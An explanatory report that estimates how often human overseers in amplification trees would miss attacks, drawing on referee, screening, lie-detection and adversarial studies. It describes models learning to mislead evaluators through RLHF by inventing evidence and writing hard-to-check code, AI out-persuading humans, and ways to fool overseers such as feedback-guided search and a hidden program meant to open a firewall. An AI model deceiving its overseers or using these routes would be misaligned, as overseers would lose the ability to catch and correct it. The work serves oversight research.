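Suppose a checker catches 29% of bad inputs, the rate at which the *BMJ*'s referees found major errors before training, and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. The 5% is an assumption, because the *BMJ* researchers did not measure false alarms. Suppose also that she rates how suspicious each input is and flags every input she rates above a threshold. Her ratings of sound inputs form a bell curve centred on 0, and her ratings of bad inputs form one with the same spread but a higher centre.

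1. If she flags 5% of sound inputs, her threshold is 1.64, because 5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.64 standard deviations above its centre.
2. If she catches 29% of bad inputs, the centre of their curve must be 0.55 below the threshold, at 1.09. Her d′ is therefore 1.09.
3. To catch 60% of bad inputs without getting any better at judging them, she has to lower the threshold to 0.84.
4. About 20% of sound inputs lie above 0.84, so her false alarm rate rises from 5% to 20%.

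A warning could therefore double her detection rate even if she learned nothing from it. How much that would help depends on how common attacks are. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, 100,000 inputs contain 100 attacks and 99,900 sound inputs. At the lower threshold she catches 60 attacks and raises about 20,000 false alarms, so about 3 in 1,000 alarms are for actual attacks.

The table compares several thresholds and adds a checker with better judgement.

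| Checker | d′ | Sound inputs flagged | Attacks caught | Real attacks per 1,000 alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1.09 | 1% | 11% | 11 |
| Starting point | 1.09 | 5% | 29% | 6 |
| Readier to flag | 1.09 | 20% | 60% | 3 |
| Better at judging | 1.90 | 5% | 60% | 12 |

The last two checkers catch the same share of attacks, but the one with better judgement raises a quarter as many false alarms. Even so, nearly 99% of her alarms are false, because attacks are so rare. If a tree stopped at every alarm, almost none of the stops would be for an attack, so it would need a way to examine flagged inputs with little effort.

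A lower criterion could also explain the whole improvement in the code-review experiment, if the control developers wrongly flagged 1% of sound code and the instructed developers about 14%. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since developers got credit only for identifying the particular flaw, and somebody who complains indiscriminately will not identify MD5 as a broken algorithm. But some developers in both groups may have noticed MD5 and thought it worth mentioning only if they knew that the review was about security.

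### When bad inputs are rare

People also become less ready to report a target when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when researchers cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%. The paper adds that even trained radiologists and airport security officers show this effect. Their targets can be nearly as rare as the attacks in the worked example. In North America, screening finds about three or four breast cancers for every 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

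Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each comparing how people searched for targets that were present about half the time with how they searched for targets that were present much less often. When targets were rare, people demanded much stronger evidence before reporting one. Their criterion shifted by an average of 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14).

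Sensitivity did not change reliably: the average difference was 0.13 standard deviations, and the confidence interval included zero. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts in the criterion, so selective publication may have exaggerated the average shift, but its direction was very consistent.

The rarity of attacks is a reason to expect an overseer to do worse than a referee. Referees are used to finding fault because good journals reject most of what they receive. In the *BMJ* training trial, each test paper contained 14 planted errors. An overseer might read hundreds of sound inputs between one attack and the next. If that made her as reluctant to flag an input as the checker in the top row of the table, she would catch 11% of attacks instead of 29%, even if she were just as able to tell attacks from sound inputs. A warning that came with every question might have little effect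 after the first few hundred questions without an attack, although none of these studies tested that.

Feedback can make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts in studies where people learned after every decision whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Without feedback, the opposite happens in some classification tasks, and people begin to count borderline cases as targets when clear ones become scarce. An overseer who never found out whether her alarms were real might therefore become either less or more ready to raise one.

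Researchers have had trouble finding a remedy for the low-prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce it, including making people slow down and having them search in pairs. The only one that helped was inserting short periods with many targets and immediate feedback into longer periods with few targets and no feedback. It also increased false alarms, as we would expect if people had only become more willing to flag items. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) still describes the effect as particularly stubborn.

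A designer could try the same approach by giving overseers occasional batches of known attacks. But this evidence comes mostly from people looking for objects in images, and nobody in these studies evaluated an argument. The effect might be smaller or larger for overseers.

### Suspicion and lies

Studies of lie detection are closer to an overseer's situation in one respect, because someone is trying to mislead the person judging. *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* summarises an analysis of more than 200 studies in which people judged 54% of statements correctly, recognising 61% of truths but only 47% of lies. If we treat a lie as a bad input, these figures give a miss rate of 53%, a false alarm rate of 39% and a d′ of about 0.2, which is much lower than in the worked example.

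These figures come from people who knew they had to judge honesty. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, argues that when nothing prompts people to think about lying, they believe what they hear and detect almost no lies. For example, when a research assistant in an experiment pretends to be another volunteer, the real volunteers hardly ever suspect it. Referees who receive invented data are in much the same position, so a warning might help just by making them consider that the data could be invented.

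Making people more suspicious once they are already judging honesty seems to help much less. Levine says that suspicion makes people better at recognising lies but worse at recognising truths, and that the two effects cancel out. In the terms used above, suspicion mainly lowers the criterion.

*The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* (Stel, Schwarz and colleagues, 2020) reviews several studies in which suspicion made little or no difference to accuracy, and one in which it made experts less accurate. The paper's own experiments suggested that distrust can make people judge honest speakers as more deceitful than liars. Levine doubts this result because the signs of lying that people mistakenly rely on, such as looking away, are mostly uninformative, so they could not mislead anyone so badly.

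Some evidence also suggests that a warning can improve judgement. In *Unconscious deception detection measured by finger skin temperature and indirect veracity judgments*, people believed 73% of true statements and 68% of lies without a warning, and 78% and 63% with one. They became better at telling the two apart without becoming more suspicious overall. But the improvement was modest, from a d′ of about 0.17 to 0.44, and people still believed most of the lies.

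An overseer might do better than these judges because she can check what an input says. Levine points out that much of the research asks people to judge a speaker's manner, which is a poor guide to honesty. People do better when they know the context, can check facts and can ask whether a claim is plausible. *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues* (2024) describes a game in which players could judge how surprising an event was. They caught 36% of lies and wrongly suspected a lie on 15% of trials. The players who were best at telling lies from truths relied more on surprise.

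How much this would help depends on what the designer lets the overseer see. A warning is more useful to an overseer who can look up the original log file than to one who has only a summary of it.

### Paying for a finished review

A journal can pay referees for completing a report or for finding errors. Only payment for completing a report has had a large controlled trial. From September 2023 to March 2024, *Critical Care Medicine* alternated every two weeks between ordinary invitations to referees and invitations that offered $250. *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion* (Cotton, Alam and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for the 715 invitations.

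When reviewers were offered pay, 49.8% of invitations led to a finished review, compared with 42.2% when they were not. The paid reviews arrived about a day sooner. Editors saw no difference in quality. *Monetary Incentives for Peer Review at a Medical Journal*, a conference abstract by Cotton and colleagues on the same trial, gives a median quality score of 75 out of 100 for both groups.

The editors rated only 205 of the 333 reports, and the papers contained no planted errors, so a small effect on the miss rate could have gone unnoticed. The offer may also have attracted some referees who would otherwise have declined. But there is no sign that the money made anyone more careful, which is not surprising, because referees received the same $250 however many problems they found.

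Paying overseers would likewise help a designer recruit enough people and get answers on time, which matters in a tree with many questions. Cotton and colleagues give no reason to think it would lower the miss rate. They estimate that paying every referee would cost their journal nearly $150,000 a year, and an amplification tree could require far more judgements than a journal does.

### Paying people to look for errors

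In 2020 a group of psychologists tried hiring people to criticise a study. They called it the Red Team Challenge, after the practice of employing a team to attack an organisation's own plans or systems. Lakens and Tiokhin (2020), in *The Red Team Challenge (Part 3)*, describe how they chose five people with different expertise from 22 volunteers and gave them three weeks to examine a paper that was ready to submit. Each received $200 and full access to the study's materials, data and code.

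The team submitted 107 reports of errors. Ruben Arslan, the neutral arbiter, counted 18 separate critical issues among them. Five were major, including two limitations of a key part of the experiment that the authors had not known about. Most of the rest concerned unclear descriptions or code that did not reproduce the results. The authors postponed submitting the paper and began a new study.

The result is encouraging, but there was no control group, so we don't know what five unpaid referees would have found with the same instructions and data. We also don't know how many errors the team missed. Some of the other 89 reports may have duplicated another report or identified something real but trivial, so they were not necessarily false alarms. Lakens and Tiokhin describe the project as a feasibility study and conclude only that such a team can work in practice.

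It also provides little evidence about paying for each error. The $200 was a flat fee. The team earned an extra $660 for the errors it found, but the money went to charity, and members said afterwards that it had not motivated them much. They were happy to look for errors for decent pay. If the challenge worked better than ordinary refereeing, the explicit instruction to find errors and the access to data may have mattered more than the payments.

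A project called ERROR pays reviewers to look for errors in published papers. According to the University of Bern's *ERROR* page, the project borrows the idea from software companies, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws in their programs. Reviewers receive a basic fee and a bonus that rises with the severity of the errors they find. The fee can reach 1,000 Swiss francs and the bonus 2,500, according to The Publication Plan's *Uncovering scientific ERRORs* (2024). Authors have to agree to the review and are also paid.

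The psychologist Russell Poldrack, who carried out the first completed review, says in The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* that he spent less effort on criticising the design than he would as a referee, and more on checking whether the author had done everything correctly. He found a coding mistake in a figure, some missing articles and some numbers the author had copied wrongly. None changed the paper's results.

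Poldrack had checked only a tenth of the articles that the paper reviewed. When the author, Jan Wessel, asked his trainees to recheck all of them, they found more mistakes and made some new ones. Paying someone to look closely evidently does not ensure that they find every mistake.

Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* reports that ERROR aims to review 100 papers in four years. Its grant of 250,000 francs comes to 2,500 francs per paper, which would not cover the highest fee and bonus for a single reviewer. Finding reviewers may also be an obstacle. Poldrack doubted that journals could add this kind of check to ordinary peer review, because they already have difficulty finding referees. An amplification tree would need people to do similar work repeatedly, at least while they were producing examples for the model to imitate.

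Rewards can also change what people notice. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when different targets carried different rewards, although rarity still influenced them more than money did. But a bonus for each attack caught could, like a warning, lead to more false alarms. If overseers lost nothing by raising a false alarm, they would earn the most by flagging everything.

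A designer could deduct pay for false alarms, but the right amount would be hard to set. Suppose a checker gains a bonus B for each attack she flags and loses a penalty C for each false alarm. Flagging an input raises her expected pay only if its chance of being an attack is greater than C ÷ (B + C). With a bonus of $100 and a penalty of $1, that threshold is about 1%.

When only one input in 1,000 is an attack, most suspicious-looking inputs have less than a 1% chance of being one, so this rule is less cautious than it sounds. With the sensitivity in the worked example, a checker who followed it would catch about 6% of attacks. The bonus would have to be about 700 times the penalty to make catching 60% worth her while. A poorly chosen bonus could therefore leave a tree less safe than a flat wage would.

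### How much allowance to make

Hoaxes that relied on invented data probably overstate an overseer's vulnerability the most. The referees had little reason to consider that the data might be false, but a designer can make an overseer consider it every time. Nobody has measured how many more of these hoaxes a warned referee would catch, and she would still need some way to check the data.

For planted errors in a paper's methods, the allowance should be smaller. If an instruction raised referees' odds of catching an error as much as it raised the developers', the *BMJ*'s detection rate would rise from 29% to about 77%, a miss rate of 23%. That is close to a best case, because the referees were already looking for such errors. Training lowered their miss rate by about 11 points at most, and checklists have added little. With both a warning and a good briefing, a miss rate between 50% and 60%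 seems more realistic. This is a judgement, not a measurement, and some of the improvement would probably come with extra false alarms.

A flat fee justifies almost no reduction in the miss rate. A reward for each error found might justify one, but neither the Red Team Challenge nor ERROR has produced a comparison we could use to estimate its size. The rarity of attacks could cancel some or all of the gain from a warning, unless the designer finds a way to keep overseers alert.

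Almost all of these figures come from checkers who had no adversary. Braz and colleagues planted common, well-known flaws without trying to disguise them. The image searches did not place targets according to where people had failed to look before, and the authors who took part in the Red Team Challenge and ERROR wanted to know about their mistakes. The judges of lies did face people trying to deceive them, and extra suspicion had only a small and inconsistent benefit. Even those liars could not practise on the person judging them.

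## Allowing for an attacker who can search

A hoaxer writes a few papers by hand and learns little from each rejection, whereas a computer search can test many thousands of inputs and keep whatever works.

An attacker's ability to search is the main reason to think that hoaxes understate an overseer's vulnerability. How much they understate it depends on who or what is searching, how many tries the search allows and how much the attacker can learn from each failure.

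### Where optimized inputs come from

Some optimized inputs come from outsiders, such as the intruder who disguises a line in a log file or a user who words a question so that the tree gives a dangerous answer. How far outsiders can search depends on their access. If they can only send questions to the finished system, its operators can limit the number of questions and may notice a suspicious series. If they have a copy of H′, the model that imitates the human overseer, they can test inputs on it in private.

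Training also produces optimized inputs if the designers reward X, the model in training, for the overseer's approval. Each scored answer is then an attempt to win approval, and training adjusts X using all of them.

The tree can even optimize inputs by accident. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed iterated amplification, describes two ways this could happen. Ideas that pass easily from one overseer to the next will spread through the tree, whether because they are true or because they are persuasive. Overseers could also start a search without realising it. Suppose one overseer describes what the user wants, and another looks for the behaviour that best fits this description. Both steps seem harmless, but the second overseer may end up with behaviour that fits the wording and that the user would hate.

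The mix of these pressures varies between versions of amplification. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the non-profit research organisation FAR.AI compared several training schemes in which a helper model assists people in training or checking a main model. The table gives FAR.AI's ratings of the main model's ability to exploit the helper, its incentive to do so, and the resulting risk.

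| Scheme | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding the main model according to a model of human preferences | Medium | High | High |
| Rewarding it according to an assisted judge, as in debates between AI systems | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Amplification by imitation | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools that only check the main model | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

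FAR.AI calls these ratings subjective, and they date from 2023. The most useful distinction is between imitation and reward. In amplification by imitation, X learns to copy the tree's answers and is not rewarded for fooling anyone. A model that consults copies of itself also has an incentive to avoid questions it would handle badly. However, it may be able to identify its own weaknesses, which is why FAR.AI rated its ability to exploit the helper as high. One bad answer could then spread through the rest of the tree.

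With imitation, then, the pressure comes mainly from outsiders and from accidental selection. Turning the tree's judgements into rewards adds constant pressure from training.

### Security and success rates

Christiano proposes measuring a system's security by how hard it is to find an input that makes the system behave badly. A hoax's success rate instead measures how often checkers accept a few bad inputs that someone has already chosen.

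An overseer can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Christiano imagines an agent that fails badly whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". If an otherwise excellent overseer had this weakness, hoaxers would almost certainly report that nothing got past her, because none of them would happen to use the phrase. An attacker who could test enough phrases would eventually find it. Conversely, an overseer could miss many ordinary mistakes even though no message could persuade her to sabotage the tree.

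Christiano also has a narrower idea of failure than a journal does. He defines an attack as a series of messages that makes someone stop cooperating, for example by getting them to lie or ignore instructions. An overseer who honestly overlooks an error has not failed in this sense, even if the error benefits whoever planted it.

This difference matters when reading his estimates, which look much more hopeful than the record of hoaxes. The *BMJ*'s referees missed 71% of major errors that nobody had optimized to escape notice. An attacker who only needs the overseer to overlook something may not need to search.

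### How repeated tries add up

Suppose that each input an attacker tries has the same small chance p of succeeding, independently of the other tries.

1. One try fails with probability 1 − p.
2. For independent tries we multiply the probabilities, so n tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^n.
3. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.001, a single try succeeds 0.1% of the time, but 1,000 tries produce at least one success 63% of the time. The last column of the table shows what would happen if a warning made each try eight times less likely to succeed.

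| Number of tries | Chance of at least one success, p = 0.001 | The same, p = 0.000125 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 20 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 12% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 71% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

If someone wrote 20 hoaxes for the overseer in the middle column, there is a 98% chance that all of them would fail. But 20 failures are weak evidence that she is safe, because they are compatible with a success rate of up to about 14% per try, at the usual 95% confidence limit.

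In practice, an attacker's tries are seldom independent, which can help either the attacker or the overseer. The formula overstates the danger if all the tries depend on the same weakness. Suppose a trick always works on one overseer in 1,000 and never on the others. An attacker who tries it 1,000 times on a single overseer still has only a 0.1% chance of success. An overseer who recognises the first few attempts may also become more suspicious of the rest.

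On the other hand, the formula understates the danger if the attacker learns from near misses. FAR.AI describes a strategy that a computer found for beating a particular Go program. The computer won only about 3% of games when it used the strategy against two other programs. A human player on the team then adapted the strategy by trial and error, and after a few games was frequently beating one of those two programs.

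Developers may also give a bad model extra tries without meaning to. FAR.AI expects that a laboratory would be reluctant to abandon an expensive model that failed a safety check, so it would adjust the training and run the check again. If a bad model has a 5% chance of passing each time, its chance of passing at least once in ten checks is 40%.

An attacker who practises on the model, H′, has to allow for differences between it and the human, H. If only half of the inputs that fool H′ also fool H, sending one of them to H works at most half the time, however long the attacker searched. But once H′ replaces H in the tree, the attacker only needs to fool H′.

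### Counting the search in bits

Christiano also suggests a way to define how hard an input is to find. He imagines choosing questions at random, using any strategy that is not actively malicious. If µ(Q) is the probability of arriving at the question Q in this way, the complexity of Q is

k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

With logarithms to base 2, complexity is measured in bits. A question that turns up on average once in 1,024 draws has a complexity of 10 bits, and each further bit doubles the average number of draws. Common questions are simple in this sense because many strategies lead to them. A long message with odd and very specific wording is complex.

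His estimate of human security is for a thoughtful AI researcher or futurist who has been briefed on every problem that designers can think of. He feels fairly safe assuming that 10^8 random questions would contain no attack on such a person, and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10^30. He does not know where between those two numbers attacks would start to appear.

These figures are judgements, but Christiano thinks a team could test the lower one. Someone who wrote a question every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week would produce about 200,000 a year, so ten people would produce two million. He guesses that with a little deliberate selection they would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as they would with random questions. If the multiple were 50, their two million questions would test the overseer as thoroughly as 100 million random ones.

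Christiano trusts 10^8, which is about 27 bits, but not 10^30, which is about 100 bits, so the gap is 73 bits. The security instruction in the code-review experiment by Braz and colleagues multiplied the odds of detection by about eight. A warning that made attacks eight times harder to find would add 3 bits, since 8 is 2^3.

This comparison is only illustrative. Braz and colleagues measured how often developers noticed common flaws, and nobody has shown that a warning makes rare attacks harder to find by the same factor. A warning might add far more than 3 bits by ruling out a whole family of attacks, or add nothing because the attack doesn't look suspicious. Still, a search can overcome an improvement that seems large in an experiment. An attacker whose computer tests inputs at a steady rate can make up for 3 bits by running it for eight hours instead of one.

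### Would a careful overseer be secure enough?

Christiano has several reasons for optimism besides the number 10^8. He considers people a fairly secure starting point, because other people cannot reliably exploit a careful person. He expects that if a test found an attack, designers could strengthen the overseer against it. He also hopes that splitting questions into simpler ones would make attacks harder to deliver.

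Security amplification combines many overseers into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them. He wants each round to multiply the attacker's work. If each round doubled that work, each would add 1 bit, and getting from 27 bits to 100 would take 73 rounds.

One objection is that attackers choose their questions deliberately. Suppose an attack depends on 100 yes-or-no choices about wording. If attackers learned only whether the finished message had worked, they might have to try all 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30. But if they could see after each change whether the overseer had become slightly more inclined to agree, they could settle the choices one at a time, in about 100 tries.

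H′ could supply this information if it gave a probability for each of the overseer's possible responses. Real attacks may not divide into separate choices so neatly, but the example shows that high complexity offers little protection when the attacker gets detailed feedback. Christiano says that his definition cannot be the right one and that he expects somebody to improve on it.

A further objection comes from Go. KataGo plays much better than any human by combining a neural network's judgement with a search through possible moves. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* compares this search to amplification. The search combines many of the network's judgements into a better one, which the network is then trained to reproduce.

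FAR.AI's researchers trained opponents to exploit KataGo. One of them won 99% of its games when KataGo did not search at all, but lost when KataGo searched as few as 32 positions. KataGo is strongly superhuman when it searches 2,048 positions, but a later opponent won 76% of its games even when KataGo searched 10 million, so no practical amount of search could remove the weakness this opponent exploited.

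Amplification might work better than KataGo's search. FAR.AI accepts that it could be more sophisticated, but points out that it would have to handle situations much more complicated than a board game. The result at least counts against assuming that a system becomes secure just because it combines more judgements and performs better.

H′ could also be easier to fool than the person it imitates. Christiano expects a competent imitation to inherit the human's weaknesses, and acknowledges that security amplification would not remove any new ones that learning introduces. In 2023, FAR.AI knew of no machine learning system for a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attacker. It gave only a 20% chance that this problem would be solved before AI transforms the economy and society.

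Christiano also says that security amplification would not protect an overseer from the model she is training. His estimates therefore apply best to questions from outsiders and to accidental selection, and are much less reassuring about a model that learns from her approval.

### People facing optimized inputs

No one has published a result from Christiano's test to compare with his estimate, but three experiments come closer to an overseer's situation than hoaxes do. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained a computer adversary on a model of human choices, then tested it on people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, rewarded language models according to stand-ins for human judgement and asked people to check the models' answers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI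 out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with expert human persuaders.

None of the three experiments in the table tested a warning that the input might be a deliberate attempt to mislead.

| Experiment | People who faced the inputs | Pay | What they knew | Source of the optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dezfouli and colleagues | 157, 139 and 364 online workers in three tasks | $0.40, plus a cent for each reward or unit earned in two of the tasks | The rules of an ordinary game | Practice against a model of human players |
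| Wen and colleagues | 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program | $1.50 to $3 per answer or $1 to $9 per program, with more for correct judgements | That they had to decide whether each output was correct, but not which model wrote it | Training for a reward that imitated human judgement |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 6,923 online participants | About £12 an hour | Not whether their partner was a person or an AI | General training, plus instructions based on earlier research |

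#### An adversary that practised on a model

In the simplest of Dezfouli's tasks, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiling face if their choice earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares, if any, would earn a reward. Its aim was to make people prefer one particular square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each over the whole task, so it could influence people only through the timing of the rewards.

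Dezfouli and colleagues first trained a model to imitate 484 people who had played without this adversary. The adversary then practised on the model before playing against new people. An attacker with a copy of H′ could practise on it in much the same way.

The new players chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% we would expect from people with no preference. The adversary had assigned most of the other square's rewards at moments when players were unlikely to choose it, so they seldom saw those rewards. Against the model, the adversary got the target square chosen 76.4% of the time, so about three-quarters of the shift from 50% carried over to real people.

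The adversary's success depended on what it had practised on. One that had practised on a simple learning algorithm achieved only 58% against the model of human players. This gives designers a reason to keep H′ private, since knowing how people behave in general may be much less useful to an attacker than having a model of the overseer.

The effects were smaller in an attention task, where people had to press a key for a common shape and hold back for a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes and did not see how each person responded. The average number of errors rose from 9.5 to 11.7. In a third task, an investment game that depends on trust, an adversary that tried to maximise its earnings made significantly more than a partner who repaid at random.

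None of these tasks involved judging an argument, and the players had no source they could check. Attacks on a model also don't always carry over to people so well. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports that slight changes to images, chosen to mislead machines, also influenced people, but far less than they influenced machines.

*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, however, reports that people agreed with machines' mistaken labels at close to the rate expected by chance once the researchers controlled for details such as which images and answers they offered. But those machines had learned to label images, while Dezfouli's model had learned to imitate people's choices. H′ also learns to imitate a person, so the carry-over from H′ to H may be closer to Dezfouli's result.

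#### Models trained for approval

Wen and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and the first model trains to score well with the second. They used it to train a model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers. They trained another model to write programs and rewarded it for passing two simple tests, because their evaluators tended to check programs with a few simple tests.

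The evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, which they could run with their own tests. Wen and colleagues report the share of wrong outputs that the evaluators accepted as correct. They call these shares "false positive rates", and this report calls them miss rates.

| Task | Source of the reward | Miss rate before training | Miss rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
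| Story questions | Model of judgements on the same kind of task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions | Model of general preferences between chatbots' replies | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training therefore multiplied the odds of a miss by between 2.2 and 2.7, while the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. Laziness does not explain the increase, because the evaluators used the full three minutes on stories both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Bonuses for correct judgements did not prevent the increase either, although the experiment had no group without bonuses to show whether they helped.

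The trained models produced mistakes that were harder to spot. They invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and made more consistent arguments for them. Some faulty programs passed every test an evaluator wrote, and their tangled structure made them hard to check by reading.

Wen and colleagues add that developers who check a few examples could be misled in the same way. Christiano's proposed test has the same problem, because an input that fools a careful overseer might also fool the person counting her failures.

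Later work cast doubt on how far these results apply to normal training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found what they consider major bugs. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments), but the model in training saw fewer than 500. They estimate that it therefore lacked the information to answer about 87% of the questions. The reward model saw none of the story, so it could reward arguments that sounded right without being able to check them.

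Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general preference model, this time giving both models enough of the story and using a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return.

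Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluations. They also accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. Wen's evaluators did accept more wrong answers, but the experiment is weak evidence that ordinary training would produce models that mislead people this much.

But the flaws in the experiment may make it more relevant to amplification trees. An overseer who sees an argument but not the document behind it is in a similar position to a reward model that never saw the story. This could easily happen when designers divide a long document into small parts. Rewarding X for her approval could then teach X to sound right, as happened in Wen's experiment.

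#### AI systems against expert persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues instructed existing models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to persuade people by giving them information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier research. They did not train a model to influence their particular participants, so their experiment involved less targeted search than the other two.

Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the changes with those after a non-political conversation. Elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, moved opinions by 8.3 points. AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1) and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

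In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by about 21 pence.

AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could say. It wrote replies of 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words in 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The limit also reduced the checkable factual claims AI made per conversation from about 37 to 12.

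Partners who made more claims tended to be more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up barely correlated with the share of claims that were false (0.05). An overseer who cannot look anything up may therefore not be able to spot false claims by judging how honest a speaker seems.

We can't convert these results into a miss rate. A person who changes her mind about a policy hasn't necessarily made a mistake, and the participants' pay did not depend on reaching a correct answer. Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the shift AI had produced fell from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points. But an overseer gives her answer straight away, so later doubts would do little to protect the tree.

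Telling an overseer that an AI wrote the input may not help much either. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Limiting how much an overseer reads at once looks more promising, since a similar limit removed AI's advantage over the best human persuaders. But AI still shifted opinions roughly as much as a well-coached elite debater.

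## Allowing for small questions, copied judgement and the power to reject

A referee reads a whole paper, while an overseer may see only a few words of the material behind her question. Christiano regards this as protection, because an attack can't influence an overseer who never reads it. But the same limit can hide the context she needs to recognise a mistake.

### Keeping the whole input away from everyone

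In meta-execution, Christiano's method of security amplification, an overseer receives a description such as "a message made up of the words [x]" rather than the message itself. Here [x] is a label for material she doesn't see. She can pass the label to other overseers and ask them questions about the material, which they can divide further. Some overseers have to look at small parts of the input, but none of them sees all of it or all of the reasoning about it.

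In the network example, an overseer might ask whether line [a] of the log records a login, and whether the account belongs to an employee. If an intruder had hidden a persuasive message in that line, it would reach only the overseers who opened [a], and each of them might see only one word of it. Everyone else would see descriptions written by other overseers. To reach them, the intruder would have to get the overseers writing the descriptions to reproduce the harmful content while they were trying to avoid producing anything dangerous.

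Christiano tries the idea out on three imagined weaknesses.

#### A magic phrase

Meta-execution could protect the overseer who fails whenever she sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". One overseer sees "solitaire", another sees "playing", and the overseers above them work with a description such as "the claim that [x] is not doing [w]", so the phrase can affect the answer without anyone reading it in full.

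This protection works even if the designers don't know which phrase is dangerous. Christiano considers that essential, because an attacker may be cleverer than they are and find weaknesses they missed.

The phrase could still turn up in an overseer's own words. An attacker might set up a situation where it is the natural thing to write, for example by asking why somebody has put away a pack of cards. Christiano suggests that overseers vary their responses at random, which would make it hard to force an unusual phrase on them. This would not help much with a common phrase, and he accepts that it probably could not protect an overseer who failed at the words "one more".

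#### An unreasonably compelling argument

Splitting up sentences doesn't protect against a bad but convincing argument, because someone eventually has to judge the argument. Christiano would split the judging too. An overseer might ask whether [x] follows from [a] and [b] without reading any of them, then consider whether a series of such answers should convince her.

If one step of an argument is wrong but persuasive, overseers can split that step further. An argument that still seems convincing in outline is harder to deal with. An overseer could review how she had judged it, then review that review, and still find the argument convincing each time. If a false argument had this property, no amount of splitting would stop it. Christiano finds it very hard to think of an example, and is not sure that such an argument would be unreasonable.

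Meta-execution should at least reduce the influence of style, because an overseer who never sees the prose cannot mistake familiar jargon for good work. The "grievance studies" writers had more success once they imitated the literature of their chosen fields. Hoaxes that rely on jargon therefore make the overseer look more vulnerable than she is.

#### An appeal to a broken intuition

People make some judgements in a few seconds and cannot explain them. Most of these may be right, but an attacker could build an argument around a wrong one. In Christiano's example, a thought experiment about simulations and torture alarms someone so much that she answers irrationally.

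When nobody can explain a reaction, overseers can't break it into parts. But they can ask the question again with the details changed, look for reasons to distrust the reaction in this case, or treat it as only one piece of evidence.

These measures help when an overseer's reaction depends on a particular wording, but much less when the intuition behind it is wrong however the question is worded. For example, people who believe that liars look away will make that mistake whatever the speaker is talking about. Referees have the same intuitions as other people, so a hoax that exploits one of them is a reasonable guide to how an overseer would react.

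### An attack on the tree as a whole

Christiano proposed meta-execution as a plausible approach, but warned that people might be unable to do useful work in such small pieces. In a note he later added to the proposal, he still found the basic approach plausible but said it was now clear that meta-execution "on its own can't work".

One critic of the proposal objected that an attacker might not need to corrupt any individual overseer. A tree that can answer a wide range of questions is probably Turing complete, meaning that with the right input and enough time it could carry out any computation a computer can. An attacker could then hide a program in the input and have the overseers run it through individually harmless steps.

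Suppose an attacker's document contains a long list of rules for replacing some words with others, and the overseers have to work out what the document implies. If each overseer applies one rule correctly, together they run the attacker's program without any of them believing anything false. The result could be any text the attacker wanted, such as an instruction to open the network's firewall.

*Surprisingly Turing-Complete* suggests that it would be difficult to design a tree without this ability. It lists software that can run arbitrary computations even though nobody intended it to, and explains that this often causes serious security problems.

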